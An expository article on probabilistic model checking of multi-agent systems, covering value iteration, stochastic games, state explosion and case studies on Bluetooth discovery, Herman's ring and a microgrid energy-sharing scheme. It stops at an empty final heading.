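# Probabilistic model checking of multi-agent systems: statistical guarantees and the state-explosion problem

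## What is checked, what is guaranteed and why the models grow

Probabilistic model checking is an automated technique for computing how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a requirement. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, which lists the states it can be in, the moves between them and the probability of each move. The engineer then writes the requirement as a formula in a formal logic. A program called a model checker computes the probability that the formula holds, or the expected value of a quantity such as time or energy use. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys about 25 years of applications, including airbag systems, pacemakers, the Bluetooth protocol and mobile robots in care homes.

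Many such systems consist of several interacting agents. Their failures often come from an unlucky combination of random events and each agent's actions, and people are bad at finding these combinations by hand. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is the main limit on what a model checker can handle.

### Two robots at a doorway

The simplest model is the Markov chain, in which the probability distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Model Checking*, also by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, defines a Markov chain as a set of states, an initial state, a matrix P whose entry P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and a labelling that attaches facts such as "crash" to states. The probabilities of the moves out of each state sum to 1, and the probability of a finite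 run is the product of the probabilities of its moves.

In a small example, two robots wait on opposite sides of a doorway. In each step, each robot tries to pass with probability 1/2, independently of the other. If exactly one tries, it gets through and the run ends safely. If both try, they crash with probability 0.2 and otherwise back off and wait again. If neither tries, they keep waiting. The model needs only three states: waiting, safe and crash. The probability that both robots try is 1/4, so a step from the waiting state leads to a crash with probability 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05. The step leads to the safe state with probability 0.5 and back to the waiting state with probability 0.45.

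Let x be the probability that they ever crash. A crash happens either in the first step or after a return to waiting, when the chance is x again, so x = 0.05 + 0.45x. This gives x = 0.05/0.55 = 1/11, or about 0.0909. Such a probability, that a run ever enters a given set of states, is called a reachability probability.

Probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, gives such requirements an exact notation by putting a probability bound around a statement about runs. "The probability that the robots ever crash is at most 0.1" becomes

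P≤0.1 [ F crash ]

where F means "eventually". The doorway satisfies this formula, since 1/11 is below 0.1. With a step limit, as in F≤3 crash, only crashes within the first three steps count. The operator U, "until", expresses order: ¬hazard U goal is true of a run that reaches the goal without meeting a hazard on the way. Model checkers also accept the query P=? [ F crash ] and return the number itself.

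### Computing the number

One unknown is easy to solve for by hand, but a larger model has one unknown per state, possibly millions, and the equations depend on each other. Value iteration, a common method for such systems, starts with the value 1 in the crash state and 0 everywhere else. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value by the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. For the waiting state this gives 0.05, then 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0725, then 0.0826, then 0.0872, and so on towards 0.0909. The k-th value is the probability of a crash within k steps, so the values never decrease and never exceed the true probability.

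It is hard to know when to stop iterating. An obvious rule is to stop once an update changes the value by less than some tolerance, such as 0.000001. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) calls such rules unsound because their claimed error bound does not hold for every model. In the doorway example, if each robot tries with probability p per step, the crash probability is p/(10 − 9p), which is about 0.0001 when p = 0.001. But the first update changes the value by only 0.001² × 0.2 = 0.0000002, which is below the tolerance, so the method stops with a result 500 times too small. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) points out that premature stopping affects practical benchmarks as well as contrived examples, and that PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, ran value iteration by default at the time.

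The remedy is to compute an upper bound too. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) does this by guessing a bound and checking it. After four updates the doorway's value is 0.0872. We guess that the true value lies below 0.0972 and apply one more update to the guess, which gives 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.0972 = 0.0937. Because the update lowered the guess, further updates will keep lowering it but never take it below the true value, which proves that the guess was an upper bound. The crash probability therefore lies between 0.0872 and 0.0972, so P≤0.1 [ F crash ] holds, and we can establish this without solving the equation. The method might in theory never finish on some models, but it finished on every applicable model in the field's standard benchmark set.

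### When the robots choose

In most real robots, a controller decides whether to try, rather than a coin toss, and the analyst may not know the controller or may still be designing it. A Markov decision process (MDP) leaves such decisions open. It specifies which actions are available in each state and, for each action, the probability distribution of the next state. A choice to which the model assigns no probabilities is called nondeterminism. A strategy, or policy, is a rule for choosing an action, or a random mix of actions, in each situation.

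Each strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain with its own crash probability, so until a strategy is chosen, the model has a range of crash probabilities. At the doorway, this range runs from 0 to 1. If one robot always tries and the other always waits, they never crash. If both try in every step, the equation becomes x = 0.2 + 0.8x, so x = 1 and they are certain to crash eventually, after five steps on average. If the robots toss coins, the crash probability is 1/11.

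That is why questions about an MDP concern the best or worst case. The formula P≤0.1 [ F crash ] is true only if it holds under every strategy, so the model checker computes the maximum crash probability. An engineer who controls the choices wants the minimum instead, along with the strategy that achieves it. The only change to value iteration is that it takes the largest or smallest value among the available actions in each state. At the doorway, successive iterations then give worst-case crash probabilities of 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and so on, approaching 1. The method does not list the strategies one by one. With 30 states and two actions in each, there are more than a billion, even counting only deterministic strategies that depend on the current state alone.

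Those simple strategies suffice for plain reachability, but with a step limit the best strategy may need to keep track of how many steps remain. In an example from a chapter by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a robot on a small grid has three steps to reach a goal. In one square it should go east if two steps remain, which succeeds with probability 0.9. If only one step remains, it should go west, because no other move can reach the goal in time.

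An MDP models all choices as if one decision-maker made them. When agents have their own goals, the right model is a stochastic game, in which several players choose. In the turn-based version, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there, and chance then determines the next state as in an MDP. Parker's *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* gives value iteration for two players with opposite goals. The method takes the maximum over actions in the first player's states and the minimum in the second player's.

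Suppose robot A wants the run to end safely and robot B, faulty or hostile, wants to prevent it. If A moves first, B can copy it. When both try, they either crash or go back to waiting, and when both wait, nothing changes, so A's chance of a safe ending is 0. If B moves first, A can do the opposite, so exactly one robot tries and the chance is 1. The modeller's choice of who moves first therefore changes the probability from 0 to 1. Neither order fits robots that decide at the same instant, which require a different kind of game.

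In the version in which A moves first, an upper bound can also fail to converge to the true value. When both robots wait, they return to the same state, so a value of 1 there carries over at every update. An iteration that starts from above therefore stays at 1, although the true value is 0. Methods that use two-sided bounds have to find such loops and treat them separately.

### Origins

The field began in the 1980s with randomised algorithms for concurrent processes, which had proved hard to verify by hand. The early questions had yes-or-no answers. *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1983) gave conditions under which a set of processes reaches its goal with probability 1 under any fair schedule (roughly, one that never neglects a process forever). A machine can check these conditions, and they depend only on which transitions exist, not on their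 probabilities. For example, the coin-tossing robots at the doorway end their run with probability 1 whether they try with probability 0.5 or 0.01. But lowering the probability of trying from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces their crash probability from 0.0909 to about 0.001.

In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis gave an algorithm that computes the exact probability that a Markov chain satisfies a formula about the order of events along a run. Its running time is exponential in the size of the formula but polynomial in the size of the model, which suits verification because, as they remark, programs tend to be large and specifications short. PCTL followed in the 1990s, first for Markov chains and then for MDPs.

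General-purpose tools then made the algorithms usable by people other than their inventors. PRISM became one of the most widely used, and its modelling language became a de facto standard. *A STORM is Coming* (2017) introduced Storm. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a program that reads PRISM models, fault trees and Petri nets, and lets users swap one solver for another. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in the 1950s, but they came late to model checking, through a logic for what coalitions of players can enforce and through PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM. Storm did not support stochastic games at its launch.

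### How joint states multiply

A state of a multi-agent model is a joint state, with one entry for each agent. If each of n agents has k local states and m actions, there are up to kⁿ joint states and mⁿ joint actions in each. The table is for agents with ten local states and three actions. Its last column gives the memory needed to store one eight-byte number per joint state, the minimum for plain value iteration.

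| Agents | Possible joint states | Joint actions per state | Memory for one value per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 800 bytes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 243 | 800 kilobytes |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 3.5 billion | 800 million terabytes |

This growth is the state-explosion problem. It depends far more on the number of agents than on the complexity of each agent, as Tripakis (2019) illustrates in *Formal System Modeling*. Ten processes with ten states each have 10¹⁰ joint states. Doubling the states per process multiplies that total by about a thousand, whereas doubling the number of processes multiplies it by ten billion.

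With more detailed agents, a model reaches the limit sooner. Five agents with 100 local states each have up to ten billion joint states, and storing one value per state can take 80 gigabytes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL*, describe the same exponential growth in computation and memory for finite MDPs that represent continuous systems, and call it a major challenge for designing controllers with guarantees. Joint actions alone can also cause the explosion. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) describes a model with two environment states and three actions per agent. Its transition table has 2 × 2 × 3ᴺ entries for N agents, or about 14 billion for twenty agents.

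Model checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but that size is exponential in the number of agents. Wang, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient control of multi-agent robust MDPs through tensor trees*, therefore describe the memory and running time of computing over joint states as exponential in the number of agents.

The figure kⁿ counts all possible joint states, but a model checker needs only those reachable from the initial state. At the doorway each robot can be waiting, through or crashed, which makes nine combinations. Only four can occur: both waiting, either one through while the other waits, and both crashed. Sometimes the saving is small. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) models Orchard, a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The fruit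 counts, the raven's position and the die allow 26,250 combinations, of which 22,469 are reachable. Rules that make agents depend on each other tend to exclude combinations. Agents that move independently can usually reach nearly all of them, so kⁿ is then a fair estimate of the work. Compressed storage can make it possible to check much larger models if they are regular enough.

### A number from the whole model, or an interval from samples

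Exhaustive checking accounts for every reachable state, one by one or in compressed form. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) gives the usual guarantee, which involves no chance, that computed and true probabilities "differ by at most a user-specified ε". Storm's default ε is one millionth, so the doorway result would be 0.090909, accurate to within a millionth. Volk and colleagues raised ε to 0.1 for the Orchard game and got a winning probability of 0.58. The precise answer is 0.63, so the error of 0.05 was within the bound.

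*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) lists four ways in which a model checker can go wrong: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms or shortcuts, rounding in floating-point arithmetic, and faults in third-party libraries. It proposes that the model checker output a certificate along with the result. A small, separate program, itself formally verified, then checks the certificate. This removes most of the need to trust the model checker.

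Statistical model checking estimates the same probabilities by simulation. A program simulates the doorway scenario 10,000 times with random numbers and counts the crashes. If there are 931 crashes, the estimate is 0.0931, and a standard bound gives an interval from 0.0795 to 0.1067 at a 95% confidence level. This means that if many people repeated the whole analysis with fresh random numbers, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value in the long run. This interval contains the true value, 1/11, but up to one in twenty would not, and the output doesn't show which ones. The interval also extends above 0.1, so it doesn't establish whether the crash probability is below 0.1, which the exhaustive method did in a handful of arithmetic operations. Making the interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many runs.

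Simulation saves memory. A run of twenty agents stores only each agent's current local state, which takes twenty entries, instead of the 10²⁰ joint states. The approach is weaker for properties without a time limit, because the program must decide when to give up on a run in which no crash has occurred. This causes no difficulty in the doorway example, where a run lasts fewer than two steps on average, but it can be a serious problem in a slow-moving model. Nondeterminism is the other weak point, because a simulator can only generate a run if something resolves every choice. If coin tosses resolve the choices, the result is about 0.09, but it applies only to robots that choose by coin toss, and the worst strategy gives 1. In their survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues accordingly consider statistical methods strongest for Markov chains without nondeterminism and for properties over a finite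 time. Parker argues that exhaustive analysis can be preferable when probability and choice interact, and that adding players strengthens the case for it. In multi-agent systems, however, having many players also makes exhaustive analysis infeasible.

### The model and the system

Both guarantees are about the model and apply to actual robots only as far as the model describes them correctly. Neither the millionth nor the 95% accounts for errors in the model.

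Small errors in a model's probabilities can affect the result, and errors in its structure can affect it much more. If the true probability of a crash when both robots try is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the chance of an eventual crash rises from 0.091 to 0.130. But the model also assumes that the robots toss their coins independently. If they run the same software and their random-number generators started from the same seed, both try or both wait in every step. One robot then never tries alone, so a crash is eventually certain. An exhaustive check of the original model would still return 1/11, and a million simulations of it would give an estimate close to 1/11.

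Model checking can expose mistakes in how people have analysed a model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study of fault-tolerant circuits in which PRISM's results revealed an error in an earlier mathematical analysis. The error had caused the design's reliability to be overestimated in some cases and underestimated in others. Finding a mistake in the model itself requires comparing it with the real system.

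When only the probabilities are uncertain, the model can include that uncertainty. Wang and colleagues point out that transition probabilities are often known only to lie within certain sets, because they come from data, from uncertain parameters or from a simplified version of a continuous system. A model checker can compute with such sets directly. Volk and colleagues did this for the Orchard game, replacing the die's exact probabilities of 1/6 with the range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable chance of winning, 0.63 with a fair die, then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. They observe that this small uncertainty about the die affects the outcome much more than the player's strategy does.

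## Wireless discovery and a self-repairing ring: checking very large regular models

If the same few patterns of moves recur throughout a model, a program can store each pattern once instead of storing one number for every joint state. Researchers have used this method to check models with tens of billions of states on an ordinary computer. Two of the best-known cases are the procedure Bluetooth devices use to find each other and a ring of processes that recovers from faults by tossing coins.

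### How Bluetooth devices find each other

Bluetooth devices hop between radio frequencies to avoid interference, so two devices that have never connected must first be on the same frequency at the same time. The searching device works in time slots of 312.5 microseconds. It sends on two frequencies in turn, listens for replies on the same two, and moves on to the next pair. It covers a list of 16 frequencies in 10 milliseconds and then repeats the list. Every 2.56 seconds it switches between this list and a second list of 16 other frequencies, and every 1.28 seconds the lists swap one frequency.

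The discoverable device saves power by sleeping. It listens on a single frequency for 11.25 milliseconds, sleeps for about 629 milliseconds and listens again. Every 1.28 seconds it moves on to the next frequency. If it receives a message, it replies two slots later and then waits a random time of up to 254 slots before listening again. Two devices that reply to the same message jam each other, and without the random wait they might keep doing so.

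In 2006 Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, used PRISM to find out how long discovery can take. They modelled one searching device and one listening device as a Markov chain. The time depends on where each device is in its cycle when the listening starts, which gives 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) possible starting states. The team computed the expected time from each.

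The team spent much of its effort shrinking the model by hand. Nothing random happens while the listening device sleeps, so they replaced 2,012 one-slot steps with a single step that counts as 2,012 slots. They also worked out in advance which listening periods would fail, and skipped those. A single model covering all 17 billion starting states was too big for their workstation, so they grouped the starting states by the frequency on which the device first listens and built a model for each of the 32 groups. In one experiment, the changes made by hand cut the model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the checking time from over 15 hours to 2 seconds.

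Each of the 32 models had about 3.4 billion states for a single reply and about 56 billion for two. The two-reply models took roughly 80 minutes to build and 165 minutes to check on a workstation with one gigabyte of memory. Storing one eight-byte number for every state of a single two-reply model would have taken about 450 gigabytes.

The first reply takes at most 2.57 seconds. In the worst case the listening device sleeps four times, because it keeps moving to frequencies that are missing from the searching device's current list. This happens from 860,160 starting states, about one in 20,000. For two replies the worst expected time is 5.18 seconds, and only 518 starting states lead to it, or one in 33 million. A simulation with randomly chosen starting states would almost certainly have missed them.

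The exact results also show that a device that sleeps before its first reply is less likely to sleep before its second. The time to the first reply and the time from the first to the second are therefore not independent, and adding them as if they were independent with the same distribution gives a small error. If all starting states are equally likely, this approximation puts the probability of at most one sleep before the second reply at 0.591, while the exact value is 0.596.

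Duflot and colleagues also compared two versions of the Bluetooth specification. Under version 1.1, the listening device waited for a random time after hearing a first message, then listened again and replied to the next one. Version 1.2 added a reply to the first message, which takes only two more slots. With all starting states equally likely, the probability of a reply without any sleep rose from 0.25 to 0.50, and the maximum number of sleeps before a reply fell from eight to four.

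These results are exhaustive for two devices. With only one listening device, two replies can never collide, so the random wait in the model only adds delay and never prevents a collision. The team obtained some results for up to five replies but could not cover all the starting states, and left additional listening devices and radio noise to later work.

### Storing a matrix as a diagram

PRISM fitted these models into memory with multi-terminal binary decision diagrams (MTBDDs). It encodes each state as a string of bits, so each entry of the transition matrix depends on the bits of the current and next states. An MTBDD represents that dependence as a series of yes-or-no tests on those bits.

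Take a device that remembers its last two coin tosses as bits a and b, where b is the more recent. In each step the old b becomes the new a, and a fresh toss becomes the new b. Writing the next bits as a′ and b′, the transition has probability 1/2 if a′ equals b, and 0 otherwise. The matrix has 16 entries:

| Current ab | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
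| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The diagram starts at a node that tests b. Each of its two branches leads to a separate node that tests a′. If b is 0, a′ = 0 leads to a leaf with value 1/2 and a′ = 1 leads to a leaf with value 0. If b is 1, the leaves are swapped. No node tests a or b′, since neither affects the probability. Three nodes and two leaves therefore represent all 16 entries.

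Two rules keep a diagram small. If two parts are identical, the program keeps one copy and points both branches at it. If both branches of a node lead to the same place, the program removes the node. The program can run the updates of value iteration directly on the diagrams. It combines the matrix's diagram with the diagram of the current values, and reuses the result for any pair of nodes it has already combined. The amount of computation then depends on the number of nodes rather than the number of states.

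With twenty remembered tosses instead of two, the matrix has about a trillion entries, but the diagram needs only 57 nodes if it tests each bit next to the one it has to match. If it tests all the current bits before any of the next bits, it needs a separate branch for every combination of the 19 bits to be compared, which means more than half a million branches and over 1.5 million nodes in total. Finding the best order is a hard computational problem, so tools rely on rules of thumb, such as placing each current bit beside its successor.

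The computed values also have to compress. The Bluetooth check produced an expected time for each of billions of states, and these fitted into one gigabyte only because they were regular too. Decision diagrams are even harder to use when players move simultaneously, because the solver then has to solve a small game in every state.

### Herman's ring

In some networks a process may use a shared resource only while it holds a token, and the processes pass the token around a ring. There should be exactly one token, but a fault can leave several. In 1990 Ted Herman published an algorithm that removes the extra tokens without central control.

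Each of N processes, where N is odd, stores one bit. A process holds a token if its bit equals that of its left neighbour. All processes act at the same moment, as follows:

- If a process's bit differs from its neighbour's, the process copies the neighbour's bit.
- If the two bits are equal, the process tosses a fair coin to set its own bit.

As a result, each token stays where it is or moves to the next process, with probability 1/2 each, and two tokens that land on the same process both vanish. The last token can't vanish because the number of tokens is always odd. The bit changes an even number of times around the ring, so with N odd, it stays the same at an odd number of places, and each of those places has a token.

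Since each process has one bit, the ring has 2ᴺ states. All of them matter, because a fault can leave the bits in any combination. In a ring of three with three tokens, the probability is 1/4 that all the tokens stay or all move. Otherwise, two collide and one remains. The ring therefore recovers in 4/3 steps on average.

McIver and Morgan's 2005 paper *An elementary proof that Herman's Ring is Θ(N²)* gives the exact expected time to stabilise from any start with three tokens. This is 4abc/N steps, where a, b and c are the distances between the tokens. It is largest when the tokens are evenly spaced, at 4N²/27, or about 0.148N². McIver and Morgan conjectured that no start, with any number of tokens, has a longer expected time. This is surprising because more tokens need more collisions. According to a survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, McIver and Morgan supported the conjecture with model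 checking but had no proof.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012) then checked every starting state of every odd ring size from 3 to 21. The table shows five of these ten sizes.

| Processes | States | Transitions | Worst expected steps | 4N²/27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 9 | 512 | 19,684 | 12.00 | 12.00 |
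| 11 | 2,048 | 177,148 | 17.45 | 17.93 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 14,348,908 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 10,460,353,204 | 65.33 | 65.33 |

In all ten sizes, the slowest start had three tokens, spaced as evenly as the ring allows. When N is not a multiple of three, as with 11, even spacing is impossible and the worst time falls a little below 4N²/27. Starts with more tokens recovered faster. In the ring of 21, the worst start with five tokens takes 63.2 steps on average, and the worst with nine takes 59.2. PRISM's unrounded figure for three tokens, 65.3305, is slightly below the exact 65.3333, probably because the iteration stopped a little early, but the error is far too small to change which start is slowest.

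How large a model a model checker can handle depends on the property being checked. For a ring of 31 processes, with more than two billion states, PRISM took under a second to build the model and confirm that the ring recovers with probability 1. This property depends only on which transitions exist, and Herman had already proved it by hand for every N. Computing expected recovery times requires solving a system of equations, and the team stopped at a ring of 21 because this took too long.

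The ring suits decision diagrams because many of its transitions share the same probability. Every possible transition has probability 1/2 raised to the number of tokens, so the matrix for 21 processes has only 11 different values among its ten billion non-zero entries. If each process instead had a slightly different coin, with a bias measured to several decimal places, the matrix could contain about five billion different values. Each would need its own leaf, and the diagram would save almost nothing.

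### From ten rings to all rings

The ten checks settled the conjecture for ten ring sizes and left N = 23 open. A pattern that holds in small rings can break in larger ones. In the same study, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also varied the coin, so that a process with a token sets its bit to 0 with probability p. Up to nine processes, the fair coin gave the lowest worst-case expected time. From eleven upwards, a biased coin did better. With 15 processes, p = 0.26 lowered the worst-case expected time from 33.3 steps to 30.4. Checking only the four ring sizes up to nine would have wrongly suggested that the fair coin is always best. With biased coins, starting with three tokens was not always the worst case.

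*Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (Bruna, Grigore and colleagues, 2016) showed that the expected time is at most 4N²/27 for all rings, a limit that three evenly spaced tokens reach. Earlier proofs had lowered the upper limit from 2N² in 2004 to 0.64N² and then to about 0.156N².

They give every arrangement of tokens a score that falls by at least 1 per step on average until a single token is left. Because the score is never negative, the expected number of steps cannot exceed the starting score. For three tokens, 4abc/N is such a score. For more tokens, earlier researchers had used a sum of products of three gaps between tokens. With K tokens, that score falls by (K − 1)/2 per step, which is faster than necessary when K is five or more, so the resulting limit of about N²/6 is too high. Bruna and colleagues subtracted a weighted sum of products of five gaps. The new score still falls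 by at least 1 per step, and the hardest part of the proof is showing that it never exceeds 4N²/27.

The theorem covers every ring size and every odd number of tokens, which model checking could not do, but it applies only to fair coins. PRISM checked only ten sizes, but for these it gives the exact worst time even when N is not a multiple of three, where the theorem gives only an upper bound. For 11 processes, the theorem's bound is 17.93 steps and the true maximum is 17.45.

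### Merging states that behave alike

A decision diagram keeps every state and stores them compactly. Another approach is to have fewer states.

Symmetry reduction uses the fact that identical agents can swap places without affecting the property being checked. For example, rotating Herman's ring by one position doesn't change the recovery time. A program can therefore choose one representative from each set of rotated states and replace any other member it reaches with that representative. For 21 processes, this cuts 2,097,152 states to 99,880. A ring of N processes allows only rotations, so the saving is at most a factor of N. If agents are fully interchangeable, only the number of agents in each local state matters, so the 10²⁰ joint states of twenty agents with ten local states each shrink to about ten million.

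The requirement must also be symmetric, meaning that rotating the ring cannot change whether it holds. This allows "exactly one process has a token" but rules out "process 1 has a token". The reduction also fails when agents differ. If one process has a different coin, rotating the ring changes where the tokens are relative to that process, so the rotated states may have different recovery times. Symmetry doesn't help with the two Bluetooth devices because they have different jobs.

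Bisimulation minimisation merges states that behave alike, whatever the reason. The program starts by grouping states with the same labels, such as "stable". It then splits any group whose members differ in their probability of moving to another group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. Each remaining group becomes a single state. In the ring of three, the six states with one token form one group and the two states with three tokens form another. Both members of the second group move to the first with probability 3/4 and stay in their own group with probability 1/4, so eight states become two. In the ring of five, 32 states become four.

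Checking any PCTL formula on the smaller model gives the same answer as checking it on the original. But states can be merged only if their probabilities match exactly. Even a difference in the sixth decimal place prevents a merge, so a model with probabilities estimated from data may hardly shrink. The usual algorithms also need the full model before they can reduce it. Duflot and colleagues ruled out bisimulation for Bluetooth because their unreduced models were too large for it.

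Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga (2026), in *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking*, argue that requiring exact matches is often too strict for realistic models. In their largest test case, a Markov chain of a fault-tolerant circuit design with 18.8 million states, turning on bisimulation minimisation reduced the total time from 1,065 seconds to 1,058.

### Cutting out steps that a requirement ignores

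Their alternative preserves the answer to only one chosen formula. Suppose the requirement is that every request eventually gets a response. If a request is followed immediately by a response, what remains to be satisfied is the same as if only the response had happened. The program can therefore replace the two steps with one whose probability is the product of their probabilities. Once no transition leads to the state in between, the program deletes it. This removes two states from a six-state example, while bisimulation removes none. Duflot's team did something similar by hand when they turned 2,012 slots of sleep into one step.

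On the circuit model, path shortcutting cut the number of states from 18,826,082 to 7,879,952. The total time fell from 1,065 seconds to 494, including about 45 seconds of preparation.

The paper reports a speedup of up to 18 times over Storm, but path shortcutting isn't the reason for it. The figure comes from a different model, a protocol for signing contracts, where Storm took 6.74 seconds on one formula and the new tool took 0.37. The tool also combines the model with the formula and removes unneeded labels before it calls Storm. With those steps on and shortcutting off, it took 0.34 seconds. The circuit model is better evidence for shortcutting, because there Matsumoto and colleagues changed nothing else.

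Shortcutting can also increase the number of transitions and the total time. When the program deletes a state, it has to connect every incoming transition to every outgoing one, so deleting a state with 100 of each can create up to 10,000 new transitions. In a model of processes electing a leader, the method removed 17 of 4,244 states, but the model that Storm had to solve grew from 5,268 transitions to 132,103. The total time rose from 0.04 seconds to 0.44.

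The method currently works only for Markov chains, so it can't handle models in which agents make choices. It also preserves the probability that a formula holds but not the number of steps in a run, so in its present form it couldn't have answered the questions about expected time in the Bluetooth study or Herman's ring.

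## An energy-sharing scheme for households: finding the gain from breaking the rules

Bluetooth devices and the processes in Herman's ring follow fixed programs, so a Markov chain can describe them completely. Households in an energy-sharing scheme, however, can break its rules if they would benefit, so checking the scheme means finding out how much a household, or a group of households, can gain by doing so.

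Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2013), checked a scheme that Hildmann and Saffre had proposed two years earlier for microgrids. In a microgrid, a neighbourhood meets its demand from local sources such as wind and solar power and has to avoid peaks in that demand.

### The rule and the score

In each time step, a manager contacts one household at random. If the household has a new job to run, such as a load of washing, it checks the current cost. If the cost is below an agreed limit, it starts the job. Otherwise it starts the job with an agreed probability. In each step, every running job costs one unit for each job then running, so three simultaneous jobs cost nine units in total.

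Chen and colleagues modelled two to seven households over three days, each divided into 16 steps of 90 minutes. PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management*, a web page about the study, includes the code for three households. A contacted household that has no job running gets one with a probability that ranges from 0.27 at night to 0.91 in the evening. The job lasts one, two, three or four steps, with equal probability. The cost limit is 1.5 and the cost includes the new job, so a household may start the job freely only when nothing else is running. Otherwise it starts the job with probability 0.8 and drops it if it doesn't.

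In each step, a household with a running job scores 1 divided by the number of jobs running, so it scores 1 if its job runs alone and 1/2 if one other job is running. In Hildmann and Saffre's earlier simulation, where every household followed the rule, peak demand and total cost fell significantly, and the households still got good value.

### Asking what a coalition can guarantee

The manager contacts only one household at a time, so a turn-based stochastic game, in which one player chooses in each state, fits the scheme well. At a busy time, a household in the game can either follow the rule or start its job with probability 1.

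To state questions about such games, Chen and colleagues defined a logic called rPATL. It takes the probability bounds of PCTL, adds bounds on expected rewards, and puts a coalition of players in front. The formula

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [ F≤45 done ]

means that players 1 and 2 have strategies that together make the probability of finishing within 45 steps at least 0.95, whatever the other players do. In the doorway game, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [ F safe ] is false if robot A moves first and true if robot B does.

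For the households, the query is

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R max=? [ F time = 49 ]

which asks for the highest expected total score that coalition C can guarantee by the end of the third day. A reward query also has to settle what a run earns if it never reaches its target. rPATL has three versions, in which such a run earns nothing, an infinite amount, or whatever it has collected. The third day always ends, so all three give the same answer here.

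To answer the query, the model checker treats the coalition as one player and everyone else as a single opponent. It then runs value iteration. In each sweep, the new value of a state s is

r(s) + opt Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where r(s) is the reward in s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and "opt" is the maximum over the actions a if a coalition member owns s and the minimum otherwise.

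Suppose there are two households and one scored step left after the current one. Household 2 has a job that will run through that last step, and household 1 has just received a new job. If household 1 ignores the rule and starts its job, both households score 1/2 in the last step. If it follows the rule, it starts the job with probability 0.8, so its expected score is only 0.4. In a query about household 1, the model checker takes the higher score, 0.5. In a query about household 2, household 1 is the opponent. Household 2's expected score is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 if household 1 follows the rule and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the model checker takes the lower score, 0.5.

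### Who gains by ignoring the limit

Chen and colleagues first computed the expected score per household when everyone follows the rule. They then let coalitions of different sizes ignore the limit. They found that individuals and small coalitions could guarantee a better expected score per household than any larger collaboration, and called this a highly undesirable weakness.

In the two-household example, household 1 raises its own score by starting its job and lowers household 2's score by the same amount, because simultaneous jobs share a total score of 1. A household that always starts also runs 25% more of the jobs it receives at busy times than one that starts with probability 0.8. A coalition of all the households cannot gain at others' expense because there are no households outside it.

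The comparison between coalition sizes is less secure. Suppose a lone household has a strategy that guarantees it a score of v, whatever the others do. If every household uses this strategy, each scores at least v, so full collaboration can provide at least v per household. Therefore, when members' scores are added up, a lone household can't guarantee itself more than full collaboration would give it, unless the model forces the others to keep to the rule.

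The article adds up the members' scores, but the published code for three households gives a coalition 1 divided by the number of running jobs only once per step, however many of its members have jobs. The code also lets households outside the coalition ignore the limit. Two members with the only two running jobs would score 1/2 each on their own, but 1/2 together as a coalition. Dividing that by the size of the coalition makes large coalitions look worse than they are. According to PRISM's notes on the model files, the published values come from files of this kind, so the reported advantage of small coalitions over large ones is probably due in large part to the scoring. A single household's temptation to break the limit does not depend on this scoring, because in the last step that matters, starting a job always earns something and dropping it earns nothing.

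A second case in the same article needs similar care. Chen and colleagues modelled sensors that must agree on the best of three targets, and asked how well a coalition of working sensors could recover from a bad state within an energy limit. A single sensor did better than any larger coalition, but the limit applied to the total energy used by the coalition's own members, so smaller coalitions had more energy per member.

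### Why simulating the rule did not reveal this

A household that follows the rule has no choices to make, so PRISM's files model compliant households as a plain Markov chain. Simulating that chain estimates the score under full compliance. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't measure what a household would earn with a different strategy.

Simulation could have revealed the gain if someone had guessed a way to cheat and simulated it. Here the obvious guess, always starting the job, would have been enough to show that a household has an incentive to break the rule, but in general a good guess is hard to find. With three households, there are 4,264 states in which household 1 has received a job at a busy time and must decide whether to follow the rule. Even if it always makes the same choice in the same state, it has 2⁴²⁶⁴ strategies, a number with 1,284 digits. Value iteration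 finds the best strategy without listing them all.

### Letting the manager cancel a job

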